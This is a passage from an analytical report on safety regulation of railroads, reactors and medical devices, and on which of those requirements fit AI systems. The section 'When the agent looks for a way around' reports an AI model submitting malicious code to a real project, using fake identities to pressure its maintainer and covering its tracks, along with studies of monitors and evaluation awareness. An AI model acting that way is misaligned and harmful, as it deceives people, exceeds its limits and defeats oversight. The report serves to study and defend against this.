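The FRA valued each life saved at $6 million, so the 3 percent column represents about 45 deaths. For safety alone to justify the cost, each life would have to be worth about $286 million. The FRA conceded that costs "would far exceed the benefits" but said Congress had left it no choice. The economist Jerry Ellig blamed Congress, whose hearings and committee reports on the 2008 act contained no analysis of costs, benefits or alternatives.

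The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, reviewed the estimate in *Positive Train Control* (2013). It agreed that costs probably outweighed benefits but had little confidence in the exact figures, because some of the data were ten years old. Better data would be unlikely to reverse the conclusion, since even the FRA's low-cost scenario came to about $15 in costs for each dollar of safety benefits.

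The FRA left business benefits out of its main estimate because they were uncertain, but including them could change the result. In its optimistic scenario, PTC would help trains run more punctually, customers would move freight from trucks to trains, and fewer people would die on highways. Society would then gain more than it spent. But the scenario depended on precise dispatching systems that at least two large railroads had already failed to develop.

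Each side had an interest in the answer. According to Progressive Railroading (2010), the Chlorine Institute said the FRA "vastly understates" the benefits, and worried that railroads would pass the cost on to chlorine shippers. The website of the engineers' union BLET reported that the railroads' trade association had publicized a study by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, which put business benefits at no more than $413 million over 20 years. Even with that amount added to the FRA's safety benefit, costs are $11 for each dollar of benefit.

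### Collisions fell before PTC arrived

Main-line collisions, the accidents PTC is best suited to prevent, had become rare before railroads finished installing it at the end of 2020. *Railroads dramatically reduced collisions in decades leading up to PTC implementation* (DiVito, 2021) gives the FRA's counts: 244 in 1975, 100 in 1985, 77 in 1995, 79 in 2005, 19 in 2015 and a preliminary 4 in 2020. PTC, which railroads were switching on line by line, and the fall in traffic during the pandemic may both have contributed to the drop after 2015.

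Ronald Batory, who then led the FRA, credited the earlier improvement to better training and certification of engineers, stricter discipline, the end of written train orders and smaller crews. Certification is a human factors rule, but the timing doesn't support giving it credit. The FRA issued the certification rule in 1991, and collisions were at least as common in 2005 as in 1995. Heavier traffic could have hidden an effect, but the steep fall after 2005 needs another explanation.

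PTC runs on main lines but rarely in yards, so derailments in the two places allow a rough comparison. The averages below come from yearly counts in the Congressional Research Service's *Freight Rail Safety Issues in the 119th Congress* (2026).

| Average per year | 2015–2019 | 2021–2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derailments on main lines | 319 | 298 | −7% |
| Derailments on yard, siding and industrial track | 993 | 852 | −14% |
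| Other incidents, except at road crossings | 576 | 632 | +10% |

Derailments fell more in the yards, where PTC is mostly absent. PTC may still be useful, but it prevents only derailments caused by speeding or a misaligned switch, and broken rails and failed wheels cause many of the others. The counts also aren't adjusted for changes in traffic. But the faster improvement in the yards makes it hard to credit PTC with the general improvement in railroad safety.

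The industry's favorite figure, a 31 percent fall in the train accident rate since 2005, has the same problem. It comes from *Rail Safety and Opportunities for Progress* (2026) by Rush and Moscoso, both executives at the Association of American Railroads. PTC can't explain most of that fall, because it covers only about 40 percent of the network and the rate of accidents caused by bad track fell by 49 percent. The timing doesn't fit PTC either, since the Congressional Research Service finds that the derailment rate dropped by 30 to 40 percent between 2004 and 2010 and then stayed fairly steady.

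The Association of American Railroads' *FRA Data Confirm Freight Rail Achieved Record Safety Performance in 2025* (2026) reports that between 2005 and 2025 the overall accident rate fell by about 40 percent and accidents caused by human factors fell by 41 percent. Human-factor accidents dropped by almost 20 percent in 2025 alone; without that year, their fall since 2005 would have been about 27 percent. The 2025 drop may be luck, and it came five years after positive train control (PTC) was fully in place.

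Most human-factor accidents are of kinds that PTC was never meant to prevent. The Government Accountability Office's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022) attributes nearly 40 percent of train accidents from 2002 to 2021 to human factors, which include setting too few hand brakes and leaving cars where they block a track. *Enhancing Canadian Railway Safety* (Rad, Soltaninejad and colleagues, 2024) found that PTC was in effect in only 232 of 10,598 American accidents and incidents from 2018 to 2022. Human error caused a smaller share of those 232 than of the rest. PTC may be the reason, but crews also make different mistakes on a main line than in a yard.

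PTC almost certainly prevents some deaths, because it stops trains that would otherwise run past a signal. The National Transportation Safety Board counted 305 deaths over 50 years, or about six a year, in accidents that it thought PTC would have prevented. Installing PTC also carried a risk. In February 2018, an Amtrak train hit a parked freight train in Cayce, South Carolina, while the signals were off so that workers could install PTC, and two of the Amtrak crew died.

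None of these figures isolates the human factors rules. The brakes would still work even if no PTC screen met the design criteria in Appendix E.

### Reactors since Three Mile Island

American reactors have improved far more. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. The NRC also counts significant events, such as the failure of an important safety system. These fell from 2.38 per reactor in 1985 to 0.10 in 1997.

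The NRC's new rules on control rooms, procedures and training took effect during the same years, along with several other changes. Many early shutdowns began with trouble in the pumps and valves that supply water to the steam generators, and companies replaced the controls. In 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant. Its ratings affect what a plant pays for insurance. Owners also wanted to sell more electricity, and at $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $960,000 in sales for each day it is shut down.

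The economist Catherine Hausman tested the financial explanation in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014). Some states opened their electricity markets to competition, which led utilities to sell about half of the country's reactors to companies that earned more only if they generated more. Hausman compared those reactors with the ones that utilities kept. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved. The study shows that profit can encourage the safety that the rules require, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. It doesn't show that regulation was unimportant, because the NRC regulated both groups.

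Shutdowns and minor events may also be a poor guide to disasters. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold the pressure. The plant's performance indicators had given no warning.

Core melts themselves are too rare to settle the matter. American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years before Three Mile Island and have run for about 4,700 since. If the risk had never changed and a single accident was equally likely in any of those years, the chance of its falling in the first 500 would be

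500 ÷ 5,200 ≈ 10 percent

So 47 years without another core melt would not quite pass the usual 5 percent test for ruling out luck. Even this calculation overstates the evidence for the rules. Three Mile Island prompted them, so the period before them was bound to include an accident. The same problem affects PTC, which was prompted by the Chatsworth collision. Whenever a disaster leads to a reform, the years afterward will probably look better even if the reform does nothing.

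### Infusion pumps

The FDA received 56,000 reports on infusion pumps before its 2010 campaign, but comparing that number with later totals would reveal little about safety. Reports on all devices have grown from several hundred thousand a year to more than two million, so reports on pumps could rise steeply even if the pumps became safer. The number of recalls is also ambiguous, because a stricter agency finds more faults.

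Serious problems have continued. In 2020 the manufacturer BD recalled its widely used Alaris pumps over software and other faults, and the FDA put the recall in its most serious class. One recall can't show whether the average pump has improved.

The better evidence for medical devices comes from the laboratory. Laura Lin, Kim Vicente and John Doyle (2001) had nurses program a commercial painkiller pump and a version with an interface redesigned on human factors principles, and the nurses made fewer errors with the redesign. Experiments like this support human factors design, but they don't show that the FDA's guidance leads manufacturers to use it well, or that patients come to less harm as a result.

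### A comparison group for close calls

Comparing companies that adopt a measure with companies that don't can give better evidence. Only 23 of nearly 800 railroads had joined the confidential close-call system by August 2022, so there are many others to compare them with. But joining is voluntary, and the railroads that joined may already have been more careful than the rest.

The system's remedies also vary in strength. In *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024) sorted the corrective actions railroads reported. About 44 percent were administrative, 27 percent were symbolic, and only 16 percent were engineering changes. If the FDA is right that design changes work better than instructions, the system probably prevents fewer accidents than it could.

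An agency could learn more about a new rule's effects by staggering it. It might require half of the companies, chosen at random, to comply in the first year and the rest two years later. This would help measure the rule's effect on frequent events such as alarms or wrong doses, but it would still reveal almost nothing about core melts.

### The case for lighter rules

The benefits of these rules are hard to find, so their costs deserve attention. Executive Order 14300 says the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guards against remote risks with too little regard for what that costs the country. It also says that only two of the reactors the NRC has authorized since 1978 have entered commercial operation. NRC chairman Ho Nieh says in the agency's *NRC Proposes Most Comprehensive Modernization of Reactor Licensing in Decades* (2026) that the rules "have not kept pace with new technologies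 and our energy needs."

Delay can also kill people. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2022) estimated that Germany's decision to close reactors after Fukushima caused about 1,100 more deaths a year, mostly from air pollution as coal plants ran more. The death toll in the United States would be lower wherever natural gas replaced the missing reactors. Still, a regulator that counts only the accidents a rule prevents will miss deaths like these.

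The savings that the NRC expects from lighter rules are uncertain as well. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes a New Licensing Framework to Accelerate Safe, High-Volume Deployment* (2026), the agency estimates that Part 57, its proposal for microreactors, would save the NRC and industry between $3.76 billion and $11.84 billion, depending on the discount rate. If the two rates are the usual 7 and 3 percent, a gap that wide implies that the typical dollar of savings arrives about 30 years from now:

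ln(11.84 ÷ 3.76) ÷ ln(1.07 ÷ 1.03) ≈ 30

The total depends heavily on how many microreactors companies build in the 2050s. The NRC expects most of the savings to come from fewer exemption requests and faster reviews. These savings are not an estimate of what human factors requirements cost.

In 2025, Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, said the executive order would weaken independent oversight and that the nuclear industry would fail if it didn't put safety first. Three Mile Island gives the second point some support, since the cleanup took nearly 12 years and cost about $1 billion.

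The freight railroads' strongest example is inspection. Rush and Moscoso describe trackside portals on one large railroad that found more than 25,000 mechanical defects in 2024, including a wheel crack that a person would almost certainly have missed. Rules written for manual inspection can make a railroad pay for both manual and automated inspection. Rush and Moscoso want automated inspection to replace some of the manual work where it performs clearly better. That is a reasonable test if someone other than the railroad checks the results.

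The repeals so far are more modest. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Repealing Outdated Railroad Workplace Safety Requirements and Making Other Improvements* (2026) mostly removes expired provisions, such as a 2005 deadline for repairing covers on track machines. It also lets railroads propose other ways of protecting bridge workers if they show these are at least as safe. The agency claims savings but gives no total.

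Two labor organizations, BMWED and TTD, supported most of the changes. They also wanted an outside party to verify each alternative and railroads to consult the unions directly, but the FRA refused both requests. It accepted their objection to ending workers' right to ask for overhead covers on older machines. Removing an expired deadline harms nobody. The refusal of outside verification matters more, because the railroad that wants the change will supply the evidence that it is safe.

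Critics also point to rules that the FRA never wrote. Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025) report that the agency has not limited how worn a rail may be, although the safety board asked for a limit about 45 years ago and a 1998 study sponsored by the FRA found that limits would improve safety. Track defects of all kinds have since killed 44 people in main-line accidents. The Independent reports that railroads also lobbied to loosen rules against crew fatigue. These examples show that an agency can spend too much on one hazard and too little on another, but they don't improve PTC's cost-benefit ratio.

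### What the water plant should pay for

The council can ask how much each measure would have to reduce the risk to be worth its cost, since it can't wait for accident statistics from its own plant.

In May 2000, contaminated drinking water in Walkerton, Ontario, killed seven people and made about 2,300 ill. The public inquiry concluded that continuous monitors for chlorine and muddiness would have prevented the outbreak. Seven deaths at the FRA's figure of $6 million each come to $42 million, so we assume a similar outbreak would cost the city $50 million in all. The yearly costs below are illustrative and assume labor at $60 an hour.

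| Measure | Cost per year | Cut in the yearly chance of an outbreak that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Manual practice, 128 hours | $7,680 | 1 in 6,500 |
| Independent cutoff | $30,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| A second operator on every shift | $525,600 | 1 in 95 |

If the chance of an outbreak without any of these measures is 1 in 200 a year, the expected loss is $250,000 a year. The cutoff pays for itself if it removes 12 percent of that risk. Even if a second operator removed all of it, the savings would not cover the salary, so the operator's other work, such as repairs, would have to be worth the rest.

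Each measure also reduces the loss left for the others to prevent. If the cutoff removes 90 percent of the risk, the remaining expected loss is $25,000 a year, and manual practice has to prevent about 31 percent of that to justify its cost, compared with 3 percent without the cutoff. The council should therefore compare each measure's cost with the loss it would prevent once the others are in place.

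## Judge which requirements fit an AI system

The independent cutoff is worthwhile partly because it suits the water plant. A sensor can measure chlorine, a valve can close, and the city has twelve hours of water in its tanks. An AI agent that handles a company's email and invoices has no obvious equivalent of that valve. Anyone copying a requirement from railroads, reactors or medical devices should first check that the AI system meets the conditions the requirement depends on.

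### Seven conditions

| Condition | Requirements that depend on it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The system has a bounded function | Function allocation, validation tests | Nobody can divide up or test work that nobody has described |
| Someone can list the hazards | Hazard logs, critical tasks, failure scenarios for training | Each starts from a known way to cause harm |
| The operator is identified | Licenses, training, limits on working hours, tests with representative users | An examiner needs someone to examine |
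| A safe state exists | Fail-safe design, stop controls, automatic fallbacks | Stopping helps only if the stopped system is safe |
| People have time to act | Credited human actions, approval of proposals, alarms, handovers | A correct decision that comes too late prevents nothing |
| The version stays the same | Validation results, simulator training, failure rates | Evidence about one version may not apply to the next |
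| A regulator can refuse approval | Guidance, and training or staffing plans that the company writes itself | A company has less reason to follow advice it can ignore |

An AI system may still be usable when a condition is missing. Sometimes the owners can create the condition by restricting what the system does. The water plant did this by letting the agent make only small changes by itself, which left the operator few enough proposals to check properly. If the owners can't do this, they should stop relying on the requirement and find a protection that doesn't need the condition.

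The safest requirements to copy are the few that depend on little else. An event recorder is useful even if nobody has listed the hazards, and so is a display that shows a measured result beside the agent's account of it.

The next table applies the conditions to three systems. It assumes that radiologists use the image reader for breast screening, and that the reactor adviser makes recommendations but controls no equipment.

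| Condition | AI reader of medical images | AI adviser in a reactor control room | General-purpose agent with access to company systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded function | Yes | Yes, if the company lists the tasks | No |
| Listed hazards | Mostly | Mostly for the plant, less so for the AI | No |
| Identified operator | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| Safe state | Yes, for a while | Yes, if operators can work without it | Only for actions that someone can undo |
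| Time to act | Yes | Depends on the task | Rarely, at the speed the agent works |
| Stable version | Between updates | If the plant controls the updates | Rarely |
| Regulator able to refuse | Yes, the FDA | Yes, the NRC, though some changes need no approval | Usually not |

### An AI reader of medical images

Software that reads mammograms does one job and makes two main kinds of error, missing a cancer or flagging a healthy woman. Its users are radiologists with known qualifications, who don't have to decide within seconds. Most requirements for medical devices therefore fit it well.

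If the software fails, radiologists can go back to reading every image themselves, but this safe state depends on having enough staff. In the Swedish trial, the software cut radiologists' reading by 44 percent, so going back would mean about 1.8 times as much reading (1 ÷ 0.56). A clinic that had reduced its staff to match would soon have a backlog. Routine screening can usually wait a few days without harm, but a six-month delay could be harmful.

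Some AI systems read medical images without a specialist. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and decides whether to refer the patient. No doctor has to interpret the photographs, so the operator is whoever takes them. In the trial behind the authorization (Abràmoff et al., 2018), clinic staff with four hours of training took the photographs, and the software could read those of 96 percent of patients. The human factors requirements still fit, but they apply to how staff use the camera instead of how a doctor judges the image.

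### An AI adviser in a control room

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States (CNSC, ONR and NRC), discusses such an adviser. The regulators sort AI systems by how seriously a failure could affect safety and by how much autonomy the AI has. Where a failure could be serious, they ask whether a person can verify the output within a reasonable time and before anyone acts on it.

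One product can pass that test for some tasks and fail it for others. An operator can easily check advice about which pump to service next week. During an accident, the same operator may have four minutes to act on advice that takes ten minutes to check. The AI is then making the decision, even though the operator still presses the button. The company should apply the test to each task on the adviser's list and switch off the advice for any task that fails.

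The hazards are also harder to list than for older equipment. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out that reactor operators can memorize the logic of a conventional circuit and notice when it misbehaves. They can't do that with a neural network, so they may distrust it too much or stop checking it. An AI system that gives advice can also create risk in a part of the plant that seems unimportant. In the regulators' example, the system recommends less maintenance on the turbine, which is not a safety system. The turbine then trips more often, each trip can shut down the reactor, and the protection systems have to work more often than they should.

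The regulators' main remedy is to use the simplest technology that will do the job and put conventional equipment around the AI to limit its outputs. The water plant's cutoff follows the same principle.

### An agent with access to company systems

Suppose a company lets an AI agent read email, edit the customer database, write software and pay invoices, and that any employee can give it work, as can other programs. An agent with 20 tools can use them in 20⁵, or 3.2 million, sequences of five steps, which is too many for anyone to cover individually in a hazard log.

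The company can still start from the harms, as the FDA allows device makers to do. The list is much shorter: money or private data leaves the company, someone loses records, or the agent deceives a person outside. The company can then use software that the agent can't change to set a limit for each harm. Payments above $500 might wait for a person's approval, and deleted files might stay in a holding area for 30 days. The holding area creates a safe state because someone can restore the files.

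As at the water plant, approval has to be selective. An agent that acts every five seconds takes 5,760 actions in an eight-hour day, so a person should review only the irreversible ones, such as payments and messages to customers.

Most agents of this kind don't need an agency's approval before a company uses them, so only the buyer can reject one. The buyer should decide whether to do so before the company depends on the product.

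### When the agent looks for a way around

The rules for railroads, reactors and medical devices assume that machines may break or confuse their users. When the rules were written, there was no reason to expect a machine to search for a way past its safeguards. An accident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows why those assumptions are now out of date.

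In July 2026, AISI was testing how well AI agents could break into a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

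In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed.

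AISI (2026) followed up in October with *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which treats the case as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model did not reliably act as intended and respect its limits. In the full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. They edited the summary of earlier work that the agent relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even though with more evidence it more often answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person.

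The researchers then added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Mythos 5 still went ahead in 3 of 25 samples, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent. A written prohibition therefore does not reliably stop the model, though companies usually put such instructions in the main prompt, where they might work better.

A wider test used 100 simulated scenarios and eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. The other four did so in 1 percent or fewer. The low figures are only partly reassuring, because newer Anthropic models more often recognized that they were in an alignment test, and GPT-5.5, which never delivered an attack, mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for stopping. Astra's high figure is also uncertain,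 because it stated in 89 percent of samples that its tools were returning made-up results.

All of this concerns cybersecurity tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence about other kinds of work. A water plant's agent has a much narrower job and no reason to create accounts. But the incident affects how much weight several familiar protections can bear:

- **Asking the agent.** A model's answer about whether an action is acceptable may not match what it does during a long task. The buyer should test behavior, not opinions.
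- **Human approval.** The maintainer was a safeguard and also a target. Validation tests should include a false explanation written to persuade the operator.
- **A second agent as a check.** One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Two agents that can exchange information are not independent.
- **Monitoring the agent's reasoning.** Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. A monitor that reads such reasoning may accept the excuse. AISI's alert came from unusual network traffic, which did not depend on what the agent wrote.

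Searching the records afterward has limits too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The company found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan left out a set of runs with internet access that included the fourth case.

The test of fit therefore needs an eighth condition, that the automation cannot alter or bypass its own protection, or persuade anyone to remove it. Nobody had to write this down for a relay or an infusion pump. The water plant meets the condition as long as the cutoff has no network connection and the operator can't switch it off at the agent's suggestion. For the company agent, separate software should hold the passwords and enforce the spending limits.

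### Changing the system after approval

According to AISI, one of the causes was that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't review that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Many suppliers update their AI systems every few weeks, so the rules for changes matter almost as much as those for the first approval.

| | Medical devices | Reactors | PTC |
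|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that need no new approval | Minor ones, and those in a plan the FDA has already authorized | Those that meet none of eight criteria and leave the license's technical limits alone | Those that don't affect a safety-critical element or reduce the system's coverage |
| Who judges a proposed change | The manufacturer, using the plan's tests | The company operating the reactor | The FRA, for changes that need approval |
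| What the agency sees | The plan, before any change | A summary at least every 24 months | Each request for approval |

Ordinarily, a device maker needs new FDA clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law lets the agency authorize a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under the FDA's guidance on such plans for AI, first finalized in December 2024, a plan should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

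Suppose a company plans to retrain its mammogram-reading software on images from a new scanner. Under the plan, the new version's detection rate must be no more than 2 percentage points below the old one's, allowing for chance, and the share of healthy women the software flags may rise by no more than half a percentage point. The test set has images from 600 women with cancer and 6,000 without.

| | Old version | New version |
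|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged, of 600 | 522 (87.0%) | 540 (90.0%) |
| Healthy women flagged, of 6,000 | 420 (7.0%) | 492 (8.2%) |

Both versions read the same images, so what counts is where they differ. The new version flags 30 cancers that the old one missed, and misses 12 that the old one flagged:

- Difference: (30 − 12) ÷ 600 = 3.0 points
- Standard error: √(30 + 12 − 18²/600) ÷ 600 ≈ 1.1 points
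- 95 percent confidence interval: about 0.9 to 5.1 points

The new version comfortably passes the test on cancers but fails the one on healthy women, because the share of them it flags has risen by 1.2 percentage points. In a program that screens 50,000 women a year, that means about 600 more false alarms for radiologists. The maker can't release this version under the plan. If the plan allows, the maker can raise the threshold for flagging an image and test again, using new images to avoid tuning the software to the test. Otherwise it has to ask the FDA.

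A plan like this can still allow a gradual decline in performance. If each version were compared only with the one before, five updates could each lose 2 points, and the share of cancers the software detects would fall from 87 to 77 percent. Each version should therefore also be compared with the one the FDA first authorized. The example also tests the software without users, so a large change in false alarms should lead to a new test with them.

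The reactor rule, Section 50.59, gives companies more freedom. A company can make a change without asking the NRC if the change meets none of the rule's eight criteria, which date from 1999, and leaves the technical limits in the license the same. A change meets one of the criteria if, for example, it would more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident or a malfunction, or create the possibility of a new type of accident. The NRC was revising Part 50 in 2026, so companies should check the criteria against the current text.

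This works well for replacing a pump, since engineers know how often pumps fail. But CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC wrote in 2024 that no method existed to calculate the probability that an AI component would fail. A company that retrains a control-room AI adviser therefore can't show with numbers that it has increased the likelihood of a malfunction no more than minimally. Since 2018 the NRC has accepted qualitative arguments for some digital equipment, but these arguments rely on features such as simple design and past operating experience, and a newly trained model has little of either. The rule also covers only the plant as described in its safety analysis report, so an adviser that the report never mentions could change every month without an evaluation, even if operators had come to depend on it.

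The PTC rule, Section 236.1021, is the strictest. It requires a railroad to get the FRA's approval before modifying a safety-critical element of the system. Since 2021 the FRA has set itself a 45-day deadline to decide, and railroads with the same type of system can apply together. A 45-day wait is tolerable for software that changes once or twice a year, but a supplier that released a new version every week would have six more waiting by the deadline for the first.

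Slow approval has a cost of its own when an update repairs a security flaw. The FDA's approach is the best basis for an AI agent because it settles the tests in advance, while there is still time to argue about them. The water plant's owners could combine it with the FRA's insistence on outside approval for the changes that matter most:

| Change to the agent | Who approves it | Test before use |
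|---|---|---|
| Security repair to the surrounding software | The plant's engineer | Replay of ten recorded days gives the same doses |
| Retrained model with the same inputs and limits | The plant's manager | Replay of 30 difficult days, then a 24-hour shadow run |
| New data source, higher dose limit or new permission | The owners, after an outside review | A new validation test with operators |
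| A much more capable model | The owners, after an outside review | A review of every existing permission, then a new validation test |

The last row comes from AISI's experience. The contract also has to forbid the supplier from changing the model remotely. Otherwise, plant staff will learn about a new version only when the doses look different.

### What nuclear regulators have concluded

In June 2023, the NRC began reviewing how its rules apply to AI, and it published the result in October 2024. The review covered its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. In November 2026, the NRC still described the framework as "generally sufficient", with some areas that might need clarification.

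The Southwest Research Institute found potential gaps in 71 of the guides it analyzed, according to NEI Magazine. Many guides imply that a person will carry out a test or take a reading. The regulations mostly require that an action happen without specifying who performs it, so an AI system could take the action without breaking the rule. That flexibility doesn't help a reviewer decide whether the AI would do it reliably.

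Matt Dennis, who leads the agency's AI work, made a similar distinction in February 2025 in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*. He called the regulations flexible enough but said matters became "a little more nuanced" when someone had to verify that an AI system could be explained and interpreted.

One of the eight categories of gaps covers training and human factors. The analysts found it unclear whether operators should train only on the controls that people still operate, and whether an AI system needs a switch for handing over control. The railroad rule that keeps engineers in practice at manual driving suggests that reactor operators should also train on any control that the safety case relies on them to take back from the AI. If the safety case never relies on operators to take back control, the company should have to show that the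 plant is safe without their doing so.

The three-country principles cover the same topics in more depth, but they are not binding and state that they are neither a requirement nor guidance. They advise companies to decide how people will notice that they need to intervene, how control will pass to them, and when it can return to the AI. They also recommend updating training as the AI changes and keeping a minimum level of qualification in jobs that AI assists. These are good points for a reviewer to ask about, though the principles give no numbers for judging the answers.

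*AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reports that an NRC working group preferred to write new guidance, such as technical reports, interim instructions for reviewers or one general guide on AI. The group put new rulemaking among the least desirable options, along with making no change and relying on standards from professional societies. The NRC's framework has a substantial gap, although the agency calls it sufficient. Dennis noted that without guidance, both the company and the reviewer find it hard to tell whether an application is complete.

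The NRC has since begun working with French and German organizations on AI that reads text, such as reports of events at reactors. That project concerns tools for regulators more than for operators. People searching for newer NRC documents may also see the term "super intelligence", or SI. According to NRC's *Artificial Intelligence*, the agency's publications are replacing "artificial intelligence" with this term, following an executive order of September 29, 2026. Both terms cover the same systems, so a document about "SI" may concern ordinary software.

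### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules on human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argues that most people can't do what these policies ask, since they often miss an algorithm's errors and override it when it is right, so the policies give a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will supposedly catch its mistakes, and that person gets the blame for any they miss.

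In 2016, Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider a commercial program's estimate of whether a defendant would commit another crime. It required that judges receive written warnings about the program's limits and not let the score determine the sentence. The court accepted the program partly because of these safeguards, but it had no evidence that the warnings would help judges use the score better.

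Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and then show by experiment that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could review the justification and the evidence before the agency used the algorithm.

Regulating the whole system, as Crootof and colleagues recommend, addresses part of this objection. The NRC expects a reactor company to test its crews on a simulator before it counts on them, and Part 53 has a class of plants whose safety case can't rely on human action at all. Under rules like these, a company can't excuse a bad machine just by naming someone to watch it. But this protection depends on the quality of the test. A federal agency's approval reassures people far more than a line in a policy, so a test with 15 users could legitimize a faulty system more effectively than the policies Green criticizes.

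The harder part of his objection is whether anyone should use the system at all. The FDA asks whether a device is safe and effective for its purpose, and most people agree that finding cancer is a good purpose. But whether a court should score defendants is disputed, and human factors testing can't settle that.

Even the water plant's owners should answer Green's question before they write any of the requirements. During the shadow run, they can compare the agent's doses with those the simple controller and an operator would have produced. If the agent is only slightly better, the owners could cancel the purchase and keep the cutoff.
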